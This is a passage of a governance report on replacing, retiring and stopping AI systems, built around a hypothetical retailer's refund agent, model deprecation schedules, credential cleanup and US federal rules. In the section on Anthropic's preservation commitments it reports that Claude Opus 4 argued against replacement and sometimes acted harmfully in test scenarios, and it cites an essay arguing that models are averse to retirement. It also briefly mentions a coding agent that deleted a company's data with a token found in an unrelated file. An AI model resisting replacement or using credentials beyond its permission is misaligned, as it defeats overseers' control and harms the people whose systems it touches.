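After a pause, the retailer may decide not to bring the refund agent back. Customers will still ask for refunds, so something else will have to handle their requests.

Moving an application to a different model is better treated as a replacement than as a change, even if the prompt and tools stay the same, because a new component now decides each case and the earlier audits are weak evidence about it. Retraining the existing model is still a change.

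### What justifies a replacement

The retailer needs to show that the successor does better on its own requests, that the gain is worth the cost of switching, and that a repair wouldn't do as well.

Suppose another supplier's agent gets 1% of payments wrong in a test on the retailer's past requests, compared with 2% for the current agent. It would make about 200 fewer mistakes a month, which saves $8,000 a month at $40 each. If switching costs $60,000 in testing, new instructions and training, the retailer recovers the money after seven and a half months. The new agent may not last much longer than that. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe their experience at the software company Verint, where suppliers' withdrawal of models has forced a change roughly every 12 months.

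Repair looks much better than replacement because engineers can fix the causes of 10 of the 12 wrong payments in the audit. If both repairs work, the agent's error rate should fall to about 0.3%, for far less than $60,000. The retailer would have a case for replacement if the repairs failed, or if the agent kept treating whatever customers pasted into their messages as true.

The replacement does not have to use AI, and NIST advises risk teams to consider semi-automated and manual methods too. For example, fixed rules could pay any refund below $100 if the courier confirms a timely return and the order has no earlier refund. If the rules settled 12,000 requests a month and staff spent five minutes on each of the other 8,000, the staff would cost about $20,000 a month. The agent's 400 ordinary mistakes cost $16,000 a month. Even if the rules and staff made no mistakes, they would cover their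 cost only by also preventing at least one serious error every five months, leaving aside the agent's running costs.

In 2026, Starbucks dropped an AI app for counting drink ingredients and went back to counting them by hand. It had introduced the app, which counted milks, syrups and other ingredients with a tablet's camera, the previous September, and used it in more than 11,000 North American locations (Stone, 2026, *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug*). The supplier, NomadGo, had advertised 99% accuracy and counts up to eight times faster than by hand, according to PYMNTS's *Starbucks Scraps AI Inventory Tool After Counting Errors*. But the app kept confusing types of milk, and after about nine months Starbucks told staff to count drink ingredients the way they already counted other stock (memo quoted in The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*).

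Even 99% accuracy can leave a lot of mistakes. NomadGo said it had counted more than 186 million items at over 11,000 restaurants in 2025. If 1% of those counts were wrong, each restaurant would have averaged about 170 errors that year. A professor of operations quoted by Fortune (2026) applauded Starbucks' decision, but outsiders can't check whether it was right without the company's error rates and labour costs. Switching was easy because staff were already using the fallback every day.

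### Why a better benchmark score is not enough

A supplier's recommended successor may well score higher on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). To examine what such gains can hide, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse if the share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

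Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the score on hard mathematics problems by 7.3 points, but results got reliably worse on 6% of the problems. On a test of following instructions, the score rose by 1.9 points despite a decline on 8.3% of the questions. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.9 points lower on the same test, but almost all of the loss disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting errors. A person might not notice such errors, but a payment server that requires the amount in a particular format may reject a refund because of them.

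Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models still made mistakes, so there might be fewer reversals on a simpler job. They also found that asking each model each question once wasn't enough to establish any of the 457 reliable changes, so the retailer should replay important cases several times.

The effect of a new model also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well passages answered search queries. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 56% to 36% under one prompt and rose from 39% to 45% under another. No single benchmark score for GPT-5 mini could have predicted both results.

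Engineers also fit tools and control software to a particular model. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a test in which a frontier model slightly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised agents worse. *Build or Adopt?* (2026), about software testing at Volvo, explains that a new model may declare a task complete earlier or later than the old one, or repeat an action. A refund agent that repeats an action might pay a customer twice. Filters may look for faults typical of the old model, and clerks may have learned where that model tends to fail, so the retailer has to measure again what share of errors they catch.

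Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, measured the damage from changing models at their company, Tursio, which sells a tool that turns plain-language questions into database searches. The tool's prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models sometimes used column names that didn't exist or left results unsorted, and GPT-4.5-preview also produced output that Tursio's software couldn't read. After engineers rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

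Both perfect scores are partly due to engineers adjusting prompts to suit those tests, so Tursio built another set of 110 questions drawn from customers' work.

At Verint, the old prompt transferred well. Casey and colleagues had to replace the model in a service that answers customer-support questions in 5.3 million chats a month. They compared 11 candidates, partly on Verint's own questions, and dropped two that couldn't keep to the required output format. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but it was expensive and unavailable in three of the four regions listed outside the US. Their main choice was Qwen3-32B, which was cheap and available in all four. They estimated that its accuracy on Verint's questions was 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2). Rewriting the prompt for another finalist, by hand and automatically, brought no clear improvement.

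Nobody yet has a reliable shortcut for predicting which cases a new model will get wrong, so the retailer has to test the model on its own cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined warning signs that take little compute, such as a model's confidence and how far its answers had shifted, and found none that works universally.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

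An organisation may have to replace a model that works well because the supplier is withdrawing it. OpenAI sets out minimum notice periods for developers, as does Anthropic in *Model deprecations*. Kim (2026) summarises Google's notice periods in *When the Model Retires*.

| Supplier | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on June 11, 2026, shutdown on December 11 |
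| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on September 30, 2026, shutdown on November 30 |
| Google | Two weeks for previews; an "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: shutdown on June 1, 2026 |

These minimums are not guaranteed, and OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, 2027. A user on its community forum complained that this was less than the required notice. Anthropic also publishes a date for each active model before which it doesn't expect to retire it. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is September 22, 2027. Cloud platforms run by Anthropic's partners set their own dates.

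Many developers replace withdrawn models too late. Kim searched public code for changes that moved applications off withdrawn models, and estimated that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Moving off the OpenAI service also required more rewriting, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

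The 82% figure overstates how many applications failed, because some were probably idle or had already stopped using the model. Kim's coders classed 40% of the late changes they confirmed as genuine as repairs to live systems. About 8% of all confirmed cases involved a silent failure, in which the software hid the error. For example, one application that was meant to identify breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

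Sixty days is too short to start from nothing, so the retailer should keep several things ready:

- **A list of every use of each model**, with its possible shutdown date and a named person who receives the supplier's notices.
- **The model's name in one setting.** Kim found it written directly into the code in 94% of cases. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends logging the model version with every decision.
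- **Stored cases with known answers**, and a strict test of output format, which the same tutorial considers more likely to break than reasoning.
- **A second model that has already passed those tests.** Software that can connect to several suppliers isn't enough, since Kim found that applications with such a layer were about as late as the rest.
- **An alarm for failed requests**, so that a missing model can't pass for a refusal.
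- **The source records behind the agent's memory.** *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises testing the new model on the old store and rebuilding its search indexes.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first time was on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Thousands protested, many with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that OpenAI restored the model as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

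OpenAI gave that explanation on January 29, 2026, when it announced the second withdrawal with 15 days' notice. It argued that newer models had the personality and settings people had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it in their custom chatbots until April 3.

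Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage may also understate demand. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o returned in August for paying users, so if OpenAI's total included free users, many of the people counted could not choose it.

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts and all carried the protest hashtag, so they can't show how common such feelings were among ordinary users. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also objected to how OpenAI had made and explained its decisions. That sample has the same bias.

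Replacing a model therefore hurts people who are attached to it, and benchmarks don't measure that harm. But attachment isn't always a reason to keep a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who saw the attachment as a safety concern, because people may oppose the withdrawal of a model they find emotionally compelling. OpenAI had already rolled back one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. Even a good reason to withdraw a model doesn't justify doing it abruptly, though. OpenAI could have let people use both models for a few months from the start and asked what they would lose. Instead, it gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before the final withdrawal, although it promises developers six months for generally available models.

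The retailer's customers are unlikely to miss a refund agent, though its staff may need time to adjust to a new one.

### Changing over

During a changeover, only one agent at a time should be able to pay a given request.

| Stage | Old agent | New agent | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Decides and pays | Decides the same requests but can't pay | The new agent meets pass criteria set in advance |
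| Cut-over date | Finishes requests it has started | Takes all new requests, with approval above $100 | The old agent has no open requests |
| Return period | Stays ready, with its payment access suspended | Does the whole job | A set date, if errors have stayed within tolerance |
| Retirement | Closes for good | Continues under normal reviews | Staff confirm that the old agent has no access left |

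Parallel running works like the shadow running that engineers use to test a change, but two different agents will probably disagree more often than two versions of the same agent. If they disagreed on 5% of 20,000 monthly requests, staff would have 1,000 cases to check each month, which would take about 167 hours at ten minutes per case. Staff should also audit some cases where the agents agree, because both may be using the same wrong policy.

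While the old agent can still be brought back, both agents should use the same up-to-date order records. Otherwise, the old agent might repeat refunds that the new one has already paid.

A forced replacement leaves little time for all this. Suppose the refund agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on January 22, 2027. To be able to go back to the old model for 30 days after switching, the retailer would have to switch by December 23. It would have 30 days from the announcement to choose, test and run a successor, just before the Christmas returns arrive.

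The same caution applies when AI replaces people. Quartz (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut more than 40 customer service jobs in 2025 and deployed an AI voice bot, but calls increased and the bank reversed the cuts. An organisation should keep the previous staff or system available until the return period ends, then shut down any old system promptly.

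## What does retiring a system involve?

After a new refund agent takes over, the retailer still has to shut the old one down for good. Organisations also retire systems without replacing them, because the job no longer exists or they don't want any system doing it.

### Grounds for retirement

There are four good reasons to retire a system:

- Its purpose has gone.
- It does more harm than the organisation tolerates, and no workable repair exists.
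- Its use is unlawful, and no lawful version would be worth running.
- Its upkeep costs more than the benefit it brings.

The last reason can apply even to a system that never makes a mistake. Suppose the retailer's online sales shrink until the refund agent handles only 500 monthly requests, while licences, monitoring and audits cost $3,000 a month. Staff paid $30 an hour and taking five minutes per request could do the same work for about $1,250.

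To justify retirement, the retailer needs evidence that the problem is likely to continue, as well as a bad record. If sales have fallen, it needs evidence that they are likely to stay low. If the agent makes too many mistakes, it needs evidence that every affordable repair has failed or that the cause is outside its control. Similarly, NIST advises organisations to decommission system components that they can't update to meet the criteria for redeployment. The refund agent doesn't yet warrant retirement by this test, because most of its known errors look cheap to fix.

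*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) recounts how Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool. Between 2014 and 2017, the company developed software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The software had learned from a decade of mostly male hires, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon ended the project after concluding that it couldn't reliably correct the bias, but a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018.

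### The steps

To retire the refund agent, the retailer could work through eight steps:

1. **Find everything that depends on the agent.** Other software may call it, and other departments may use its output in their reports. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends searching code, settings and scheduled scripts for a model's name. It warns that such a search misses names kept in environment files and password stores. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by access key and model, which can reveal a program that everyone had forgotten.
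2. **Arrange the fallback.** Even if the retailer has stopped selling online, someone has to handle refunds on the last orders.
3. **Tell users.** Customers and staff need to know the closing date, who will take over and how to challenge an old decision.
4. **Stop new requests and scheduled jobs.** These include nightly retries and any scripts that the agent created itself.
5. **Revoke keys and accounts.** Engineers cancel the agent's access at the payment server, the order database and the model supplier.
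6. **Settle open cases.** Staff finish each one from their own accounts, with the same checks as in a pause.
7. **Decide what to delete and what to keep.**
8. **Confirm the shutdown by test.** Engineers try every old key and check that each system rejects it.

The last step should be to test the agent's permissions, because testing only the model can be misleading. Requests to a model that Anthropic has retired fail, but TecAdmin reported in November 2026 that Google would start sending requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer models on December 1. A forgotten program that used one of the older models could therefore keep running on a model that nobody at the retailer had chosen or tested.

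Engineers should also watch the payment server's logs for at least as long as the longest interval between scheduled jobs, because a one-week test could miss a script that runs every three months.

### Forgotten agents with working credentials

An agent that is still running after everyone believes it has been retired is more dangerous than one in normal use, because nobody audits its work, updates its instructions or reads its alerts. If a leftover job retried five old claims every night and paid $60 on each, it would pay out about $110,000 a year. The payments might look ordinary, since they would come from an account that the server had accepted for years.

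A forgotten key is a risk even if the agent never runs again. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and an attacker could use a retired agent's key in the same way. Deleting the agent's copy of a key doesn't help if other copies exist, so the service that accepts the key has to stop accepting it.

Shared credentials make a system harder to retire. Suppose the refund agent and the retailer's website use the same payment key. If engineers revoke it, the website can't take orders, so they may be tempted to leave the key active. They should give the website its own key before revoking the old one. NHIMG, which publishes a trade journal on the digital identities of software and AI agents, warns that shared credentials, inherited permissions and automated triggers can keep "mostly retired" systems running. It adds that auditors usually ask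 for evidence of both revocation and the handling of stored data.

The retailer can make retirement much easier by preparing for it at launch. Each agent should have its own credentials, with an expiry date and a named owner. When the retailer retires the agent, the owner can then produce a complete list of its credentials instead of relying on engineers to remember what they set up two years earlier.

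### What to delete and what to keep

NIST warns that indiscriminately deleting a retired system and its records can increase an organisation's risk. A customer may dispute a refund months later, or investigators may need to know how a fraud worked. NIST therefore recommends a policy that states where the organisation will store the system and its records, and for how long. The policy should also cover anything needed to understand the system or run it again, such as its predictions, explanations, usernames and passwords.

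The retailer can cancel all access to live services and keep only the credentials that open a sealed, offline copy.

Keeping everything is also risky, because thieves can steal stored data and staff can misuse it. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it, although they may keep what they need to meet a legal duty or defend a claim. So the retailer has to decide separately for each kind of material:

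| Material | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|
| Payments and the reasons for them | Keep them for as long as customers can dispute them or tax law requires |
| Prompt, policy documents, tool settings and model version | Archive them together, so that investigators can see what the agent was working from |
| Customers' messages and photographs | Delete them when the period for disputes ends, except in open cases |
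| Access keys | Revoke them, and keep a record of what each one allowed |
| Copies in search indexes, test systems and backups | Delete them on the same schedule as the originals |

The retailer shouldn't count on being able to rerun old cases. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the stored decisions may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

The EU AI Act's *Article 18* sets a much longer period for some records. The provider of a high-risk AI system must keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years, including the technical documentation, the description of the provider's quality management, and its formal declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A system for screening job applicants would generally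 count as high-risk, but a refund agent probably would not.

The ten years start when the provider puts the system on the market or into service, regardless of when it retires the system. A provider that launched a system in January 2028 and retired it in 2030 would have to keep the documents until January 2038. If it retired the system after 12 years, the period would already have ended, though it might have other reasons to keep the records. The duty takes effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Member states must also decide how the documents will remain available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes.

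Most of these documents describe the system rather than the people it dealt with, so keeping them mostly doesn't conflict with the duty to delete personal data. Logs are more difficult because they often contain personal data. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that providers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months. A provider could meet both duties by storing logs separately from the technical documents and giving each its own deletion date.

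### What outlasts the shutdown

Switching off a system doesn't reverse its past decisions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms and the consequences, found that most owners who abandoned one after deployment did not reconsider the harmful decisions they had already made with it. Some offered compensation or symbolic amends, but none in the study did so for psychological or other non-material harm. One supplier, PredPol, instead renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its crime-prediction software.

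British exam boards were a rare exception because, after protests in 2020, they withdrew the grades that a formula had produced and issued new ones. Even this correction was incomplete, according to *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which studied the formula's effects in Bangladesh. Students in more than 160 countries take A levels, the British school-leaving exams that many universities use for admission. When the boards cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, they asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject, with no ties. The formula then adjusted the grades, partly based on each school's earlier results.

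The boards published the adjusted grades on August 11. Six days later, Cambridge, one of the boards, withdrew them and promised that no student would receive less than the teacher's estimate. But teachers had chosen some of those estimates to fit the ranking, which they had drawn up only because the formula needed it. The boards didn't ask them to grade again. Many teachers had also expected the formula to raise their marks, because they were used to marking practice exams strictly. The correction would also have left in place any estimates that were too low for that reason.

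Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, 44 of them twice, and had 103 informal conversations. All 14 teachers said they would have graded differently without the ranking. This is good evidence that the formula continued to influence grades after the boards dropped it, but it can't show how many grades were wrong, because nobody regraded the students. The grades of all 33 students rose or stayed the same. In the second interviews, the researchers explained their idea of a lasting "imprint" before asking people to reflect on it, which may have influenced the answers. The formula was a simple statistical adjustment, not sophisticated machine learning, but people can reorganise their work around an AI system's inputs in the same way.

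The refund agent could leave similar traces. If it labelled some customers as likely fraudsters, clerks may keep refusing them refunds because the labels are still in the records. If engineers train a successor on the agent's past decisions, the successor may learn the agent's mistakes. Before retiring the agent, staff should mark which labels and decisions came from it so that others can find and correct them later.

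### A protocol for what remains

Frimpong, a researcher at SBS Swiss Business School, calls such remnants "AI debris" and sorts them into six kinds, each with a question a reviewer can answer from evidence.

| Kind of debris | What a reviewer should ask | Possible example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the organisation, even if the system never affected them? | Shoppers stay away after reading about refused refunds |
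| Accountability | Can the organisation name the person responsible for putting things right? | Complaints about the agent have no owner |
| Capability | Could staff do the job competently without the system? | Clerks no longer know the returns policy |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Old fraud labels remain on customers' accounts |
| Procedure | Do staff follow steps that assume the system still exists? | A form still asks for the agent's risk score |
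| Equity | Do particular people still bear harm from past decisions? | Customers are still waiting for money the agent wrongly refused |

Frimpong also proposes a 13-step protocol. The organisation records why it is withdrawing the system, freezes an archive of its outputs and logs, and documents what the system was for and how people actually used it. Staff review incidents and near misses, then look for each kind of debris. The organisation keeps a route open for appeals, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, makes corrections, informs the public where appropriate, and applies the lessons when it buys its next system. For each step, the protocol lists documents that an auditor should be able to find, such as a comparison of working procedures before and after the withdrawal.

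Nobody has tested the protocol, and the evidence for the underlying idea consists of two cases. The first is Amazon's hiring tool, and Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how it affected recruiters after its withdrawal. The second is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

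The Dutch case shows that serious harm can continue long after a system is shut down. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm's own lasting effects, because the inquiry condemned the authority's conduct as a whole and the figures don't show how much of the harm the algorithm caused.

Frimpong also doubts that many organisations would adopt the protocol voluntarily, since they would have to document their own failures and name someone responsible. Those with the least to hide would be the most willing. He therefore suggests that regulators and large customers require it, with some legal protection for organisations that report honestly. All 13 steps would probably be excessive for a refund desk, but a manager could answer the six questions in an afternoon.

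### Models that nobody can recall

An organisation can fully retire a model only if it controls every copy. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a guide that applies NIST's framework to such models. It points out that a developer who publishes or leaks the weights can't decommission the systems that others build with them. The developer can delete its own copy, publish a warning and stop offering support, but other people can still run the model on their own machines.

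*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists this loss of control as a separate risk and adds that models with downloadable weights are easier to modify for misuse. It suggests that developers vet users and make them accept terms before they can download the weights. Terms may discourage some misuse, but they don't enable a developer to retrieve a copy from someone who ignores them.

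Most of the protection therefore has to come before release. For the most capable models, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers first offer access only through a service they control, and publish the weights only after enough time and testing have revealed no substantial harm. They cite xAI's staged release of Grok-1 as an example, but say they don't know what safety tests xAI ran before publishing the weights. They also recommend planning how to tell users why a model is being withdrawn and what they can use instead, and this notice may be all the developer can do once the weights are published.

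The retailer could still retire an agent that ran on a downloaded model by following the same steps as for any other agent. Using a downloaded model would also give the retailer some protection against forced replacement, which is why TecAdmin recommends such models for jobs that don't need the newest model.

### Why Anthropic keeps withdrawn models

A supplier that has kept a model's weights private can withdraw the model from use without destroying it. Anthropic promises in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It says it has to withdraw older models because the cost and complexity of offering models rise roughly in proportion to the number offered. Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than offering it, and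 lets the company bring it back later.

Anthropic gives four reasons for softening the effects of retirement:

- **Safety.** In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when it had no ethical way to prevent this, it sometimes took harmful actions. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to behave this way if retirement is less final.
- **Users.** Some people value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.
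- **Research.** Scientists can learn more by comparing old models with new ones.
- **The models' own welfare.** Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason. It doesn't know whether models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then introduced a standard process and published a support page. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers may depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the interview, so they are uncertain evidence of what, if anything, the model wants.

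Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can apply for access. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after it expressed interest, in an interview, in sharing its reflections. Opus 3 is still in use, so it isn't retired in the sense used here. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models, so a business that depends on one can't assume that preserved weights will be available to run.

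Critics think these measures fall short. Fiora Starlight argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement and that withdrawing them is disrespectful. Newer models show less aversion, but Starlight suspects that this is an unhealthy adaptation to how the companies treat them. If both aversion and its absence count as signs of harm, models' statements about retirement can't establish whether it harms them. Preserving the weights is a sensible precaution while that question remains open, because deletion is the one step that can't be reversed.

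## Who decides, and when do official rules settle the outcome?

Each of the six decisions needs someone with the authority to make it, and that person's budget can distort the choice. Suppose the head of customer service owns the refund agent and would have to pay about $12,000 a week for staff to replace it during a pause. The suspected fraud would cost the retailer $40,000 a week, but only a quarter of that would come out of the customer service budget. The owner would be spending $12,000 to save the department $10,000, which is a reason to keep the agent running even if the fraud is certain. The retailer as a whole should pause the agent once the fraud is more than 30% likely, because the expected loss is then greater than the $12,000 cost of pausing.

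### Owner, reviewer and the person who can stop the system

The owner should still take part in the decision, because the owner usually knows best what the work involves and who would suffer if it stopped. The main US rules for federal agencies keep the owner in charge but require a second opinion. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, encourages agencies to let the official accountable for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. If the AI could seriously affect people, that official must sign an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects. A reviewer from the same agency who took no part in development checks the assessment for gaps, and the official must have the reviewer's comments when deciding.

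This reviewer can object but can't refuse. The Federal Reserve asks for more in its 2026 guidance to banks. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A reviewer under M-25-21 could have the first two and still be unable to get a system changed. The Federal Reserve also warns that the groups who develop and validate models may have conflicting incentives, but it judges a review by its rigour, not by which department the reviewers belong to. Moving a reviewer to another department achieves little if their bonus still depends on launches.

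Agencies face a similar conflict at a higher level. OMB requires each agency to have a Chief AI Officer, who must both promote the use of AI and oversee compliance with the rules on its risks. An officer who does both jobs well will sometimes have to stop a project they championed.

Someone also needs the power to stop the system at short notice. OMB requires a fail-safe for high-impact AI where practicable, but doesn't specify who may use it. The EU AI Act comes closer to specifying this, by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is especially important at night, when a junior engineer may be the only person who has seen the alert.

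The retailer could divide the decisions like this and name each person in its decision record:

| Decision about the refund agent | Who can make it | Check on that person |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment or one type of claim | Any clerk or fraud analyst | The duty manager looks at every hold the same day |
| Stop the whole agent | The duty manager, the engineer on call or an automatic limit | A written threshold for stopping |
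| Restart the agent or restore its authority | One senior manager outside customer service | An independent reviewer must agree |
| Continue above the risk tolerance | The owner, in writing and until a set date | The reviewer can refer the decision to the finance director |
| Change, replace or retire the agent | The owner | The reviewer examines the evidence first |

### Many people to stop, few to restart

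The retailer has good reason to let several people stop the agent. A needless stop usually costs less than a missed fault, and the first person to notice a fault is often a clerk rather than a manager. If fraudsters find a way to get false claims approved and submit ten $20,000 claims overnight, the retailer could lose $200,000 while a clerk waits until morning for a manager to stop the agent.

Several people are also more likely to notice a fault than one person. If five people each have an independent 40% chance of spotting a fault within a week, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

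The objection to making the agent easy to stop is that mistaken stops cause outages, and their costs also add up. Suppose each person stops the agent by mistake once every two years, and each mistaken stop lasts a day and costs about $1,700. Five people would cause 2.5 mistaken stops a year, costing about $4,300, while fifty would cause 25, costing about $43,000. Fifty people would almost certainly spot a fault in its first week, but if the fault costs $40,000 a week, this would save only about $3,100 per fault compared with five people. The retailer would need about 12 such faults a year to justify giving the other 45 people a stop button.

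Needless stops do other damage. Customers wait longer, and managers who have dealt with several false alarms may start to ignore real ones. A fraudster might provoke a stop, hoping that overworked staff will check claims less carefully than the agent did. Stopping some systems is itself dangerous. OMB gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm and could not do so if it had to wait for a person's approval.

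The retailer can reduce these problems without taking away the clerks' power to stop claims. Clerks could hold only the type of claim that worries them, so that a mistaken stop delays a few hundred customers instead of thousands. A manager would have to confirm or lift each hold within a few hours, but the hold would stay in place until someone decided. A written threshold, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an urgent alert, also spares staff an argument about whether the alert is serious enough.

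Managers also shouldn't punish people for stops that turn out to be needless. If pausing is worthwhile whenever fraud is at least 30% likely, seven out of ten stops made right at that threshold will be false alarms, even though stopping was the right decision each time. A year without a false alarm may mean that staff are too afraid to stop the agent.

Restarting calls for the opposite arrangement because the evidence takes time to gather and someone has to consider all of it together. If several managers could each approve a restart, an impatient owner could keep asking until one agreed. Suppose four managers judge independently and each would wrongly approve an unsafe restart 10% of the time. An owner who could ask all four would get a wrong approval 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Requiring all four to agree would almost eliminate wrong approvals but could delay a sound restart for weeks.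 A reasonable compromise for a refund desk is to have one accountable manager who approves restarts and one reviewer who can refuse them. These recommendations come from reasoning about the consequences of mistakes and delays, not from trials of different stopping rules, so the retailer should count its own needless and late stops and adjust the arrangement.

### When a US agency must stop using AI

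Occasionally a regulator makes the decision itself, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. More often, official rules forbid an organisation from running the system unchanged and let it choose among the other options.

M-25-21 works this way for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who receives benefits. Adding a human approver doesn't automatically stop a use from being high-impact, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by reducing a system's autonomy.

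If high-impact AI performs below an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies with the OMB memorandum again. In this report's terms, that is a pause with a restart criterion. If the agency can't adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the AI, which normally means retiring it. OMB doesn't define an appropriate level, so each agency has to set its own.

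OMB also gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. If a use didn't comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. Because this wording refers only to the AI functionality, a benefits office could, for example, switch off an AI fraud score and keep running the claims database it belongs to. These requirements don't cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

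An agency with a non-compliant use had several ways to respond:

| Response | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the minimum practices | The official who accepts the risk | All seven practices, with a signed impact assessment |
| Stop the AI function | The agency | It must do so safely |
| Waive a practice | The Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate the decision | Written reasons, a report to OMB within 30 days, yearly renewal and a public summary |
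| Run the use as a pilot | The Chief AI Officer | Limited scale and duration, with a choice for participants where possible |
| Decide that the use isn't high-impact | An appropriate agency official | For presumed uses, written notice to the Chief AI Officer and a public summary; OMB can ask to see the reasons |

A waiver is deliberately hard to get, because the Chief AI Officer has to find that following the rule would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. A decision that a use isn't high-impact removes all seven requirements. It doesn't need the Chief AI Officer's approval or yearly renewal, although the officer can overturn it at any time.

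### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

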